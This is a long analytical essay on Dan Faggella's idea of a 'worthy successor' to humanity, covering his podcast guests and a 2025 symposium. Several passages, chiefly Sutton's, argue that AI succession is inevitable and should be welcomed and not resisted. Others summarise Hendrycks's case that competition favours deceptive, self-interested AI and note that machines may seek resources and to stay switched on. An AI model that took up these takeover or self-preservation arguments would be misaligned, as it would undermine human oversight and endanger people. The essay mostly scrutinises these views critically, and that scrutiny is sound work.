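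Faggella was evidently willing to interview people from most positions on his matrix, including several who had little sympathy for his long-term aim. The Trajectory lists Andrea Miotti on "A Human-First AI Future" in December 2024 and Connor Leahy on "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race" in January 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, appeared two weeks after Leahy to discuss human augmentation as a safer route. The eighth episode, with Craig Mundie, was subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later", which is nearly the reverse of the order Leahy's title suggests.

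He also recorded interviews about relations between the United States and China, the two countries he expects to lead the race. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, discussed how to avoid an AI race while keeping America strong. At a safety meeting in Paris in 2025, Faggella interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark, and he also spoke to Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher on the UN's advisory body on AI. According to the notes on Castbox, Faggella had asked the investor Jaan Tallinn who on that body had good ideas about governing AGI, and Tallinn immediately named Yi.

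The successor series later took over. All eight episodes that Faggella released between 12 December 2025 and early March 2026 belonged to it.

### The successions he would prevent

In their January 2026 conversation, Wright and Faggella discussed whether Faggella was a "successionist" and compared successionism with accelerationism. Faggella's published views fit the basic meaning of "successionist", whatever he prefers to call himself. They do not make him an accelerationist, because he thinks developing AI quickly could produce a successor that nobody should want.

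Faggella and Wright also discussed which forms of succession to avoid. Faggella told Koetsier that people should not hand the future to whatever machine a race happens to produce first. His standard rules out an unconscious heir, however capable. He also wants to prevent a succession by war, in which states fight over AGI with autonomous and biological weapons and might leave no heir at all.

Faggella hopes for a gentle handover to a good heir, but he expects people to have very little say in it. He told Koetsier that he would love to merge with a greater intelligence and help it grow, but doubted this was realistic. He argued that minds a billion times faster and more creative than ours would have no more reason to consult us than we have to consult goldfinches about criminal law. The best outcome he could imagine was people living as uploaded minds in a "sugar cube" of computing hardware.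 They might experience a trillion years of bliss while perhaps six hours passed outside, until the greater intelligence found a better use for the hardware.

He called this charity. The heir could withdraw it at any time, so the people in the sugar cube would depend entirely on the heir's kindness, which his standard does not require. Anyone who wanted even this modest ending would have to ensure that kindness before the handover, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

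### Does the caution follow?

Anyone who wants a good successor has reason to fear a bad one, which might be impossible to remove and could prevent a better one from ever arising. Even a tiny improvement in the odds of a good successor could justify a long delay. Suppose a good successor would flourish for a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Waiting fifty years to build it would lose one twenty-millionth of that time. If people had a 50 per cent chance of getting a good successor now, the wait would be worth it even if it raised the chance only to 50.00001 per cent.

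This leaves out the danger of waiting. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear war or some other disaster would end everything during those fifty years, the wait would have to raise the chance of a good successor to a little over 50.5 per cent to be worthwhile. That is still a small improvement, but if nobody used the time to find out how to tell a conscious machine from an unconscious one, waiting would only add risk.

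Faggella wrote in the governance essay that unregulated competition, and the conflict it caused, might produce a "vastly more capable" AI that was better at surviving, learning and spreading through the galaxy. These are among the qualities he wants in a successor, so someone who judged successors by capability and staying power alone might welcome the arms race as the harshest available test. Faggella can answer that a successor must also be conscious, and there is no reason to think that the machines best at winning a war would feel anything.

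Faggella's caution also depends on other developers being cautious. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, a rival will build the machine instead, perhaps a few months later. A company that believed it understood worthiness better than its competitors could therefore use his argument as a reason to build first. He wrote that organisations would try to control AGI while appearing "virtuous and benevolent", and claiming "we are building the worthy one" would help them appear that way. He can reply that such a company should be working for an international agreement, but he also thinks the agreement will probably fail, and he has not said what a conscientious developer should do in that case.

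"A little while" is also too vague to establish when to move from B2 to B3. Yampolskiy doesn't need a date because he never wants to make that move, but Faggella does. Without a test that a machine could pass, governments would have no way to know when to stop waiting.

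## The first six interviews, July to October 2024

Between 26 July and 25 October 2024, Faggella released six long interviews on The Trajectory under the heading "Worthy Successor", in which he asked guests what a successor would have to be like. The guests were, in order, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. Sutton went furthest in accepting that machines will take over from people. Bostrom and Aaronson both wanted the future to keep something human, but they differed on what.

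### The format

Faggella has three standing questions for the podcast, which he repeats in the notes to *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, the interview with Bach: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what posthuman future people are moving towards or should be, and what anyone should do about it. The successor series focuses on the second. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson recalled that their 85 minutes of conversation included almost nothing technical. Faggella asked him what kind of AI, "if any", would be a worthy successor, how AIs and humans should treat each other, whether any morality is objective, and, at the end, what principles should guide regulation.

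The series was Faggella's second. From March to June 2024 he had run "AGI Destinations", with five guests, and his episode titles show how little some of them wanted an AI successor. Jaan Tallinn argued for a pause, and the AI researcher Dileep George's episode was called "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor".

The new series had a more loaded premise. In the notes to the first episode, *AGI That Saves Room for Us*, Faggella promised to discuss the "preferable and non-preferable futures humanity might strive towards". By the fourth, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, he was exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Someone who thinks no machine deserves that role could easily answer the first question, but would have to reject the second's assumption that some do.

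Faggella announced Bach's interview as the last in the series. He later restarted the series, and its 26th episode was an interview with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel.

### Richard Sutton's case for succession

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a signal that rewards success. At the time, he also worked at Keen Technologies, an AGI company he ran with the programmer John Carmack. Faggella called the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

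By then Sutton had been arguing for succession for at least a year. In a June 2023 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He thought people would inevitably extend their own abilities with technology, so the freedom of enhanced beings was already a moral question. He said AIs kept in an inferior position might one day assert themselves as successors, and he advised against resisting their rise. Two weeks later he gave a keynote, "AI Succession", at a conference in Shanghai, according to a copy of his list of talks on the Korean blog fishpoint.

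The complaint about slavery depends on the machines being moral patients. If they are, the complaint is serious, but people could also avoid enslaving them by not making them. Sutton thinks that option is unavailable, and he defends this view most fully in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He argued there, in four steps, that succession to AI or to humans augmented by AI is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four steps.

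Sutton's first claim is close to Faggella's opinion that agreement about humanity's future is "probably impossible". But stopping superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might require much less agreement than deciding how to run the world. Governments that disagree about nearly everything have agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep because the reward for cheating is larger, though only a few companies can currently make the most advanced chips. Sutton's argument also requires that every such agreement will eventually fail, which a lack of consensus makes plausible but doesn't prove.

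The last step fits the history of species better than the history of people. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees largely because humans are more intelligent. But within a country, the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Physicists, for example, have built bombs for politicians who could not have understood the equations. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a politician is tiny compared with the one he has in mind. That reply seems right for a machine that pursues its own goals, but it is less clearly right for one like Moravec's earthbound robots, whose makers would build them to enjoy serving.

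His conclusion also covers augmented humans, whom he counts as successors. Turing Post quoted him as putting "technologically enhanced humans" first in the line of succession and AIs after them. A world in which our great-grandchildren had brain implants and ran everything themselves would satisfy his conclusion.

### Whether to welcome it

Something inevitable can still be unwelcome. Sutton told Patel he wanted to be realistic about the situation and then ask how people should feel about it. He gave two main reasons for feeling positive.

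Sutton's first argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would complete that work, a triumph for science and the humanities. His second takes "the point of view of the universe". He divides cosmic history into four stages: dust, stars and their planets, life, and now designed things. Living things are replicators, so parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Engineers who did understand it could change it deliberately and much faster, and their designs could go on to design others. He thinks people should be proud to bring about this transition.

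Sutton's contrast between replication and design is illuminating but weaker than he suggests, partly because of his own research programme. He expects the powerful AI of the future to learn from experience. *Experience beats knowledge*, in NUS News, reports that he defined experience in a Singapore lecture as the data a being gets when it interacts with the world. Engineers might fully understand the learning rule of such an agent and still have little idea what it had learned after a century on its own, which would put them in a similar position to parents.

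The same research programme weakens the case for calling AIs our children. Moravec could call machines our children because they would carry human culture. Sutton wants agents to rely less on what humans have written, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company he has since founded with a former student to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Such agents might inherit little from humanity beyond their learning rule. Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice, though he found it odd that anyone could choose something people feel so strongly about. Adoptive parents also choose their kin, but they usually raise the child, and humans might have little part in raising agents that learn from their own experience.

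A transition on this scale can still be bad. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs was also a turning point. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" for the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. From that standpoint, the good of eight billion living people still counts, and somebody has to weigh it against whatever the designed beings gain.

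### Did humanity ever have control?

Patel agreed that AI succession was much like handing the world to a later generation of humans, but he did not find this reassuring. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that people would worry about giving the next generation power if they learned it would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most of humanity has never had much influence, and that most people do not affect who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. Even as a citizen, he said, he often feels that states are out of control. He added that how people feel about change depends on how they rate the present, and that he is open to change because he rates the present as "pretty bad".

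He is right that very few individuals have any say over nuclear weapons. But those who do need food and breathable air, usually have families, and depend on millions of others who can strike, desert or refuse an order. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report an attack. Even a government that nobody controls is made of people, which limits what it is likely to do to people. Humanity could lose that protection if machines could run the power stations and the armies by themselves, even if no one has ever steered humanity as a whole.

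Patel replied that the kind of change matters. A Russian who hated the tsar in the early 1900s had good reason to want change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind before joining the Bolsheviks. Sutton conceded that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have their way because they were here first. He found it rather aggressive to insist that the future evolve as one person wants, since others want something else and the result is conflict. He thought people would do better to work on their own lives and families, over which they have more control.

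This is a decent objection to anyone who wants to plan the galaxy's future, including Faggella. It works less well against people who only want to survive. A villager who objects to a reservoir that will flood her valley is not trying to govern the country, and her family is one of the "local goals" Sutton tells people to look after.

Patel then proposed treating AIs somewhat as parents treat children. A parent should not decide that a son will be president, but can raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this had never stopped people from educating their children. Sutton accepted that people might teach general principles, and added one of his own, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

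He called this very important, and it is the most reassuring thing he said, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people consent. And if no authority can speak for humanity, as he claims in his first step, none can make sure that people who refuse are left alone. Voluntary succession might work for someone who chooses an implant. For everyone else, it would require an institution strong enough to restrain the most intelligent beings on Earth, and his fourth step implies that such an institution would not last.

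### Sutton's politics of AI

Sutton does not want that kind of institution. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at a Los Angeles mathematics institute, he argued that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid central control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. He wants people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", a phrase he also used in a Canadian talk covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. There, he told the audience that philosophy was only his hobby and that he spent his days programming.

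This is nearly the reverse of Faggella's proposal for a world body to steer AI. Sutton's fear is reasonable, because a body with enough power to stop everyone else from building AGI could abuse that power, and no one would be left to check it. But decentralisation is hard to reconcile with his claim that the most intelligent things gain power. It would last only if many minds stayed roughly equal, because if one pulled ahead, the others would cooperate on its terms.

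Sutton told Patel that a digital mind might try to pull ahead by sending out copies of itself to learn different things and then absorbing what they brought back. He warned that this might fail because the returning copies could carry viruses or hidden goals that would take over the mind that absorbed them. "You can lose your mind this way," he said. The warning also applies to Faggella's demand for endless growth. A mind that takes in new values without limit may stop being the one people judged worthy, but screening out new values would limit its growth.

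Sutton is dismissive of the danger to humans. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". Some people surely do benefit from that fear, and companies that sell AI benefit from confidence in it, but neither fact shows how dangerous the technology is. Four days after the Trajectory interview, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI extinction, released an 86-minute response, Doom Debates' *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (2024). Shapira contrasted Sutton's picture of AI as the next step in human evolution with the view that it is an extinction risk comparable to nuclear weapons. A person could accept both descriptions. Sutton's optimistic prediction about whether AI will kill everyone tends to hide the separate moral question of whether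 AI's existence would make up for those deaths.

He also has no equivalent of Faggella's two traits. In the conversation with Patel, he conceded that some successions would be bad but named no property that would make a successor unfit. In his four steps, he predicts that power will pass to the most intelligent entities, which might feel nothing.

### Nick Bostrom: leaving room

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied long-term risks until it closed in April 2024. His interview, released three months later, draws on his book *Deep Utopia* and on the possibility that AI will "go right", according to Mofibo's *AGI That Saves Room for Us*. The book describes a world in which machines do every job better than people can, and Bostrom asks how people could find purpose when no one needs their work. Faggella's worry is very different, because he thinks that what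 matters most in the universe would be happening outside human lives.

The title claim, that a good AGI would save room for us, has some arithmetic behind it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman compared three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that could get far more wellbeing out of them:

- Humans get everything.
- Digital minds get everything.
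- Digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Someone who wants only the greatest total wellbeing would prefer to give everything to digital minds, but would find it about 99.99 per cent as good to leave one ten-thousandth to humans. Ordinary humans would prefer to have everything themselves. But Shulman and Bostrom suggested that people might find the same division more than 90 per cent as desirable, because an economy of digital minds might be so large that one ten-thousandth of it would make every human rich.

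This considerably weakens the idea that people must give way to greater minds. Even if Faggella is right that such minds would have greater goods, removing the last humans would add at most a little value, and it would end billions of lives.

The arrangement would be hard to sustain. Faggella's reading list for the episode included *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had been a guest in June. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection, because they vary, later versions keep traits of earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour systems that deceive people and look after their own interests. An AI that sets aside land and energy for humans gives up resources that a more selfish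 rival keeps. One part in ten thousand is a small share, and minds that cooperated even loosely could probably spare it, but in Hendrycks's account nobody makes the rival contribute. Bostrom's future therefore needs some form of coordination, which Sutton distrusts, before the machines are in charge.

### Scott Aaronson: values that grow out of ours

In the interview, Aaronson, who works at the University of Texas at Austin, attacked "meat chauvinism", the prejudice that a mind counts only if it is made of flesh. He and Faggella disagreed about how strange the successor's morality could be.

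Faggella kept suggesting that an AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that people need to make peace with this. Aaronson thought every thriving civilisation, however primitive or advanced, might agree on the Golden Rule, just as they would all agree that five is a prime number. If he was wrong, and the morality of our AI or cyborg descendants would be utterly alien, he found it hard to have any preferences about their future and would just enjoy life while he could.

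The second answer concerns the central part of Faggella's definition, that people should hand over the future *gladly*. If they cannot understand anything the successor cares about, they have no more reason to be glad than to be horrified. They might trust it because it was clever, but a clever and utterly alien mind could care about things they would hate if they understood them. The further Faggella pushes the comparison with snails, the less sense it makes to say that people would hand over the future gladly.

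The first answer is more hopeful but less certain. When readers of his blog challenged him, Aaronson explained that he was not confident that morality is objective and only wanted the possibility considered. He pointed out that humans are the only animals known to understand complex numbers (numbers that include the square root of minus one), yet no one concludes that these numbers are a human quirk. Faggella replied in the same comments that he suspected the Golden Rule was mostly a mammalian habit that minds far beyond ours would not share. He hoped Aaronson was right, because a fundamental moral truth might secure our wellbeing under AGI, but he was "not wildly optimistic".

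Faggella seems to have the better argument in this exchange. If a mind denies that five is prime, another mind can show it the mistake, but a mind that understands the Golden Rule perfectly may still have no wish to follow it, particularly if it is so powerful that it never needs anyone to return a favour. This raises a difficulty for Faggella's own position, because his standard does not require a successor to be kind to humans, and here he doubted that morality alone would make it kind.

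The title of the episode distinguishes values that evolve from values that are replaced. The history of slavery shows how values might evolve. Many people in ancient Athens took slavery for granted, but a modern person could explain to them why it was wrong by starting from things they already believed, such as that being enslaved is a misfortune. A successor whose values grew out of ours could, at least in principle, explain them to us in the same way. The distinction is not sharp, because a long enough series of small steps, each of which makes sense to the generation before, could end at values as strange to us as ours would be to a snail. It would still rule out a machine whose values had no connection with human ones from the start.

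Aaronson also has an idea about what, if anything, makes people special. Anyone with access to a computer program can copy it, return it to an earlier state and predict what it will do. He suspects that nobody could do this to a human mind, perhaps because the details that matter depend on quantum states, which the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments with a story about an evil scientist who steals a baby, Alice, at night, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared and recorded, and returns her before morning. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. The scientist could use his records to copy the relevant state, so under Aaronson's idea Alice lacks what makes a person special. Kosoy asked whether Bob should stop loving her if he found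 out.

The obvious answer is that he should not, so being impossible to copy cannot be what makes Alice matter. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Aaronson had said he would give up his speculation if evidence undermined it. But he denied that a choice must either follow predictably from its causes or be mere noise. Someone may have good reasons for each of two options, and nobody may be able to predict which one they will choose. This does not give him a test for successors, but it would give people a reason to hesitate before replacing a mind that exists only once with one that has a backup.

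For now, Aaronson wanted the rival camps in AI safety to treat each other better. In September 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Aaronson didn't object to opponents who had thought the bill through, but he thought it wasn't worth taking seriously people who called the whole subject hysteria and weren't troubled that many leading scientists disagreed. The governor vetoed the bill sixteen days after the episode came out.

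### Anders Sandberg: many kinds of mind

Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and works at the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research in Stockholm. The title of his episode, *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*, suggests many kinds of minds rather than a single heir. This matches his earlier work. In 2001 he defended morphological freedom, a person's right to change their own body, which he said includes the right to refuse change. A society that respected this right would therefore include both people with new bodies and senses and people who wanted neither.

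A future like that could extend the range of value, as Faggella wants, without anyone having to say in advance which mind deserved to steer it. If one line of development turned out to be empty or miserable, the others would still be there. But more kinds of mind could include more kinds of tormentor, so even someone who welcomed variety would have to stop some of them. Morphological freedom offers a place to begin, because it forbids one being to remake another against its will. Humans would lose their place at the top but keep the right to go on as they are.

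### Jeff Hawkins: saving what people know

Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, a pocket computer of the 1990s, and later co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain. Faggella called his episode "Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us". Hawkins had explained why knowledge matters so much to him in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He divided the human brain into old parts, which serve the genes by producing fear, aggression and the urge to reproduce, and the neocortex, which builds a model of the world. He valued humanity for that model, meaning everything people have found out about the universe and themselves, and thought it would be a great loss if it vanished with our species.

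He therefore proposed what he called estate planning for humanity. One idea was to put a constantly updated archive, like Wikipedia, on satellites orbiting the sun, where it could long outlast people. Another was to place objects in orbit that would block a little sunlight in a pattern too odd to be natural, so distant astronomers would know someone had been here.

This resembles Moravec's account of culture outliving biology, but Hawkins does not share Moravec's enthusiasm for a takeover. He argued that a machine with something like a neocortex would not want to dominate anyone unless engineers gave it drives like those of the old brain. He worried more about people, who already have those drives and now have powerful technology. Doubters may answer that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. If he is right, intelligent machines could look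 after human knowledge without pushing humans aside.

Hawkins's archive would be an odd successor by Faggella's standards, because it could perfectly preserve every poem and proof while circling a dead planet, with nobody to enjoy them. It is still better insurance than most, since nobody would have to leave and it would be useful to whoever came next, including our own descendants after a collapse.

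### Joscha Bach: the longest games

Bach was working on strategy for the AI company Liquid AI when Faggella interviewed him about building an AGI to play "the longest games". An example Bach has used in talks to explain what an agent is helps clarify the phrase. A thermostat reacts only to the present temperature. If it could also model the future, and knew that the sun would warm the room in an hour, it could choose between heating now and waiting. It would then have begun to act for the sake of something that had not happened yet. On this account, agents differ in how far ahead they can look. A bacterium can look ahead seconds, a farmer a year or more, and a civilisation far enough to plant oaks. An AGI that played the longest games would act for a future further off than people can plan for.

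Game theory offers a reason to think such a player might also be decent. Suppose two players each earn 3 points a round if they cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and that a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. In a single round, cheating always earns more. Now suppose each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another, and that a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. Steady cooperation then earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, while cheating at once earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. A player therefore loses more by cheating if it expects the game to last longer.

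Moravec used similar reasoning when he predicted that his long-lived Exes would guard their reputations. But once people could neither help nor hurt an AGI, it would lose nothing by cheating them, however long it expected to play. A very long game might even put them in more danger, since the land they live on would be useful for ages. A successor that played the longest games would protect humans only if it also cared about them, or at least expected to meet someone who did.

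The standard also leaves open who should play. People would meet it if they could look far enough ahead, perhaps with the help of machines. Otherwise, it would favour whatever could see that far.

### Who rejected replacement?

Guests in the series do not necessarily endorse Faggella's idea. Bostrom rejects a future that leaves no room for humans, and Aaronson rejects the replacement of human values, though he would not reject a mind because it is made of silicon. Hawkins's archive and Sandberg's morphological freedom do not require people to be replaced, and Bach's longest games leave open whether they would be. Sutton accepts succession outright but wants it to be voluntary. The table draws on the guests' books and talks as well as the interviews.

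| Guest | What a successor should be or do | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Flourish while saving room for us | They stay, perhaps on a tiny and very rich share of resources |
| Sutton | Carry on the age of design; he names no required trait | They give way to AIs or become augmented, he hopes voluntarily |
| Sandberg | Widen the variety of minds and values | They may change themselves or stay as they are |
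| Aaronson | Develop human values without replacing them | They matter, and so might minds not made of flesh |
| Hawkins | Preserve what people have learned | They need not leave, but their knowledge should outlast them |
| Bach | Play the longest games | Open, since the standard does not depend on species |

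## The San Francisco symposium, June 2025

On a Sunday afternoon in June 2025, about a hundred people met in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge to hear three talks on what should come after humanity. Faggella organised the event and called it "Worthy Successor". Kylie Robison attended and reported on it for WIRED on 11 June in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World*. Tangermann retold her report for the news site Futurism in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, and wrote that the guests had gathered "over the weekend". That would put the event on 8 June, though a retelling is weak evidence.

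Faggella told Robison that the event was "very much focused on posthuman transition", as opposed to AGI that would serve people as a tool for ever. He uses the same phrase in *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, the notes to a podcast interview with one of the symposium's speakers, to describe the show's subject, which includes merging people with machines. A "transition" might therefore be something living people go through, as Moravec hoped, or something that happens once they are gone, and someone who would welcome the first might find the second appalling.

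The theme also narrowed the discussion. In Faggella's 2024 interviews, a guest such as Dileep George could argue that AI should stay a tool. People who held that view had less reason to attend this Sunday event. If the audience liked the idea of a successor, that would therefore be very weak evidence of how many AI researchers like it.

### Faggella's reason for holding it

Faggella told Robison that people at the big AI labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". He said Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had once been frank about the danger but were now racing to build AGI.

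He has a point about incentives, since a company looking for investors and customers gains little by talking about human extinction. But Altman and Hassabis both signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, when their companies were already competing hard. Robison noted that Musk still talked about the risks. Many people in the field would dispute that the end of humanity is "likely". In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

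Faggella's complaint is more convincing when limited to the idea that AI should replace humanity. An executive can say that AI might kill everyone and then present the company as the careful one, but it is much harder to say that the company's own product ought to replace people. At a private house, laboratory staff could discuss this idea without speaking for their employers, although a journalist was present and they would return to the same incentives at work.

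### Ginevra Davis and "cosmic alignment"

Ginevra Davis, a New York writer, spoke first. By Robison's account, she warned that it might be impossible to translate human values into AI, and that machines may never understand what it is like to be conscious. She thought it short-sighted to hard-code human preferences into a system as fixed instructions. Instead, she proposed "cosmic alignment", which means building an AI to look for deeper and more universal values that nobody has discovered yet. Her slides repeatedly showed people on a grassy hill above a futuristic city, suggesting that the future she imagined still included humans.

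The case against fixed values is strong. If someone in 1750 had built a powerful machine and written the respectable opinions of the day into it, the machine might still be defending slavery. People today presumably hold some views their descendants will find just as shocking, and nobody knows which ones.

But developers rarely hard-code values now. They commonly train a language model on human judgements of its answers, so that it picks up preferences nobody has written down, and they can retrain it when those preferences change. In 2004 Yudkowsky went further and proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would not be stuck with the values of 1750, but its standard would still come from human beings. Davis's objection to fixed instructions doesn't apply to this proposal. To argue for cosmic alignment, she also needs to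 claim that some values hold regardless of what people would want, even after long reflection.

Aaronson took that possibility seriously when he discussed the Golden Rule with Faggella, who doubted it. Faggella and Davis both talk about undiscovered value, but this doubt makes their views less alike than they sound. An undiscovered good might be good for some creatures and bad for others, whereas a universal value would have authority over every mind, even those that didn't enjoy it. Davis's view depends on universal values, which are much harder to defend than the new goods Faggella needs.

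It also matters whether people could understand the new values. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), Today's General Counsel's summary of the WIRED report for company lawyers, describes them as "beyond current human understanding", whereas Robison wrote only that people had not discovered them. Nobody had discovered calculus in 1500, but a teacher could have explained it to a bright student then. A machine could likewise teach us values we had merely not discovered, and we could check its reasoning. But if the values were beyond our understanding, we could not tell whether the machine had found a deep moral truth or made a mistake. If it announced that the good of the universe required it to dismantle Europe, people would have only their own values to help them decide whether to believe it.

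Davis's doubt about consciousness creates another problem for her proposal. A machine that felt nothing could still learn much about human values, because people can tell it that pain hurts and that friendship is worth having. But if it came across a good that nobody had experienced, it couldn't feel that the thing was good, and nobody could tell it so. An unconscious machine would therefore be better able to learn existing values, which Davis thinks might be impossible to pass on, than to discover new ones, as she wants it to.

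### Michael Edward Johnson and "the good"

Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher and neuroscientist, gave the second talk. According to Robison, Johnson argued that people sense a radical technological change coming but have no principled way to think about how it will affect human values. He reasoned that if consciousness is "the home of value", building AI without understanding consciousness is a dangerous gamble, because people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't.

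Caution alone does not remove this danger, because guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. If engineers had a hundred conscious machines and a hundred unconscious ones, and relied on a test that was right 60 per cent of the time for each kind, they would use 40 conscious machines as tools and hand power to 40 unconscious ones. If they demanded stronger evidence of consciousness, they might hand power to only 15 unconscious machines but use 70 conscious ones as tools. They could reduce both numbers only by finding a better test or building fewer machines. Johnson's argument is therefore a good reason to study consciousness first, and an equally good reason to stop building until somebody has succeeded.

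The part of the argument about trust needs more support. People trust bridges and calculators, which feel nothing, and don't trust every person who can suffer. A conscious machine might still lie or enjoy cruelty. Consciousness matters more if the machine will be the only being left, which is why Faggella would reject a successor that lacked consciousness even if it kept every promise.

Johnson did not want AI to follow human commands forever. He proposed teaching both humans and machines to pursue "the good", and was the only one of the three speakers whose proposal included improving people. Robison observed that Johnson gave no precise definition of "the good", though Johnson insisted that it wasn't mystical and hoped science could define it.

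His earlier work gives some idea of what he has in mind. At the Qualia Research Institute, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience, he developed the Symmetry Theory of Valence. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The theory assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object that captures its whole structure. It proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. If someone could work out the object for a machine's experience, they could in principle calculate whether the machine was enjoying itself, without relying on what it said.

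This would be remarkable, but there is no agreed way to derive the object in question from a brain or a computer. Even a perfect measure of pleasantness would not measure the good, because a torturer may enjoy torturing people. And if the most symmetrical experience were simple and unchanging, the highest score could go to an AI that stays in one state of bliss for ever, which Faggella would reject because it had stopped developing.

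*A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson, 2024) lists Faggella's 2023 essay as its first reference, so Johnson had been working on the idea for at least a year before the symposium. He argues there that atoms are a sturdier foundation for a theory of consciousness than bits. Many philosophers are functionalists, who think anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. Johnson instead bases his account on the physics of whatever runs the program. On his view, two computers could run identical software and feel different things, or one of them might feel nothing.

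If he is right, the program that Moravec's robot surgeon installs could match the brain's signals perfectly while the patient's experience faded or turned into something else, and the patient would go on reporting that all was well. Developers who wanted a conscious heir would also have to choose their chips as carefully as their training methods, since no software could make up for the wrong hardware. Functionalists would reply that if a change of material makes no difference to anything a mind does, including what it says about its feelings, there is little reason to think it changes the feelings.

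Johnson agrees with Faggella about how limited human experience is. In the podcast notes, Faggella credits him with the view that it is "just one tiny corner" of a vast space of possible minds. This view supports the hope that there are goods we have never experienced, but presumably there are also unfamiliar agonies. Someone who took it seriously would want at least a rough understanding of that space before anyone explored it.

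### Faggella's closing talk

Faggella spoke last and argued for what he calls axiological cosmism, again citing Spinoza and Nietzsche. He said a successor needs consciousness and autopoiesis, and that people should build something able to find new value rather than cling to what they already have. He also warned that the race to AGI was reckless and that humanity might not be ready for what it was building.

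Johnson's account of what a successor inherits differs from Davis's and Faggella's. Davis thinks human values may not survive translation into a machine, which would be a disaster for anyone who wanted a successor to share them. Faggella can accept that loss fairly calmly, since he mainly wants to pass on the capacity to find value. Johnson requires more of a successor. If humans and machines pursue the same good, a successor that treated people cruelly would presumably have failed to learn it, whereas a successor could have both of Faggella's traits and still be cruel.

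Davis's and Faggella's views conflict much more on consciousness, although Robison reported no argument between them. If machines can never understand what it is like to be conscious because they can never be conscious, Faggella's worthy successor is impossible. But Davis could mean only that a machine's experiences might be so unlike ours that it would never understand human ones. Faggella's successor would then be possible, but much less likely to care about us.

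Johnson's argument could fix a weakness in Faggella's politics. Faggella has said that people should guide AI cautiously for "a little while" before they build posthuman minds, but not when to stop waiting. Johnson's partial answer is to wait until someone understands consciousness. That might take a very long time, and the second trait would still need checking, but a government could tell whether it was making progress.

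None of the three speakers argued that humans should keep control of the future. Robison wrote that they assumed superintelligence was coming soon. They disagreed only about how to produce a good successor, whereas a sceptic such as Yampolskiy would have objected to the symposium's premise.

### Who was there

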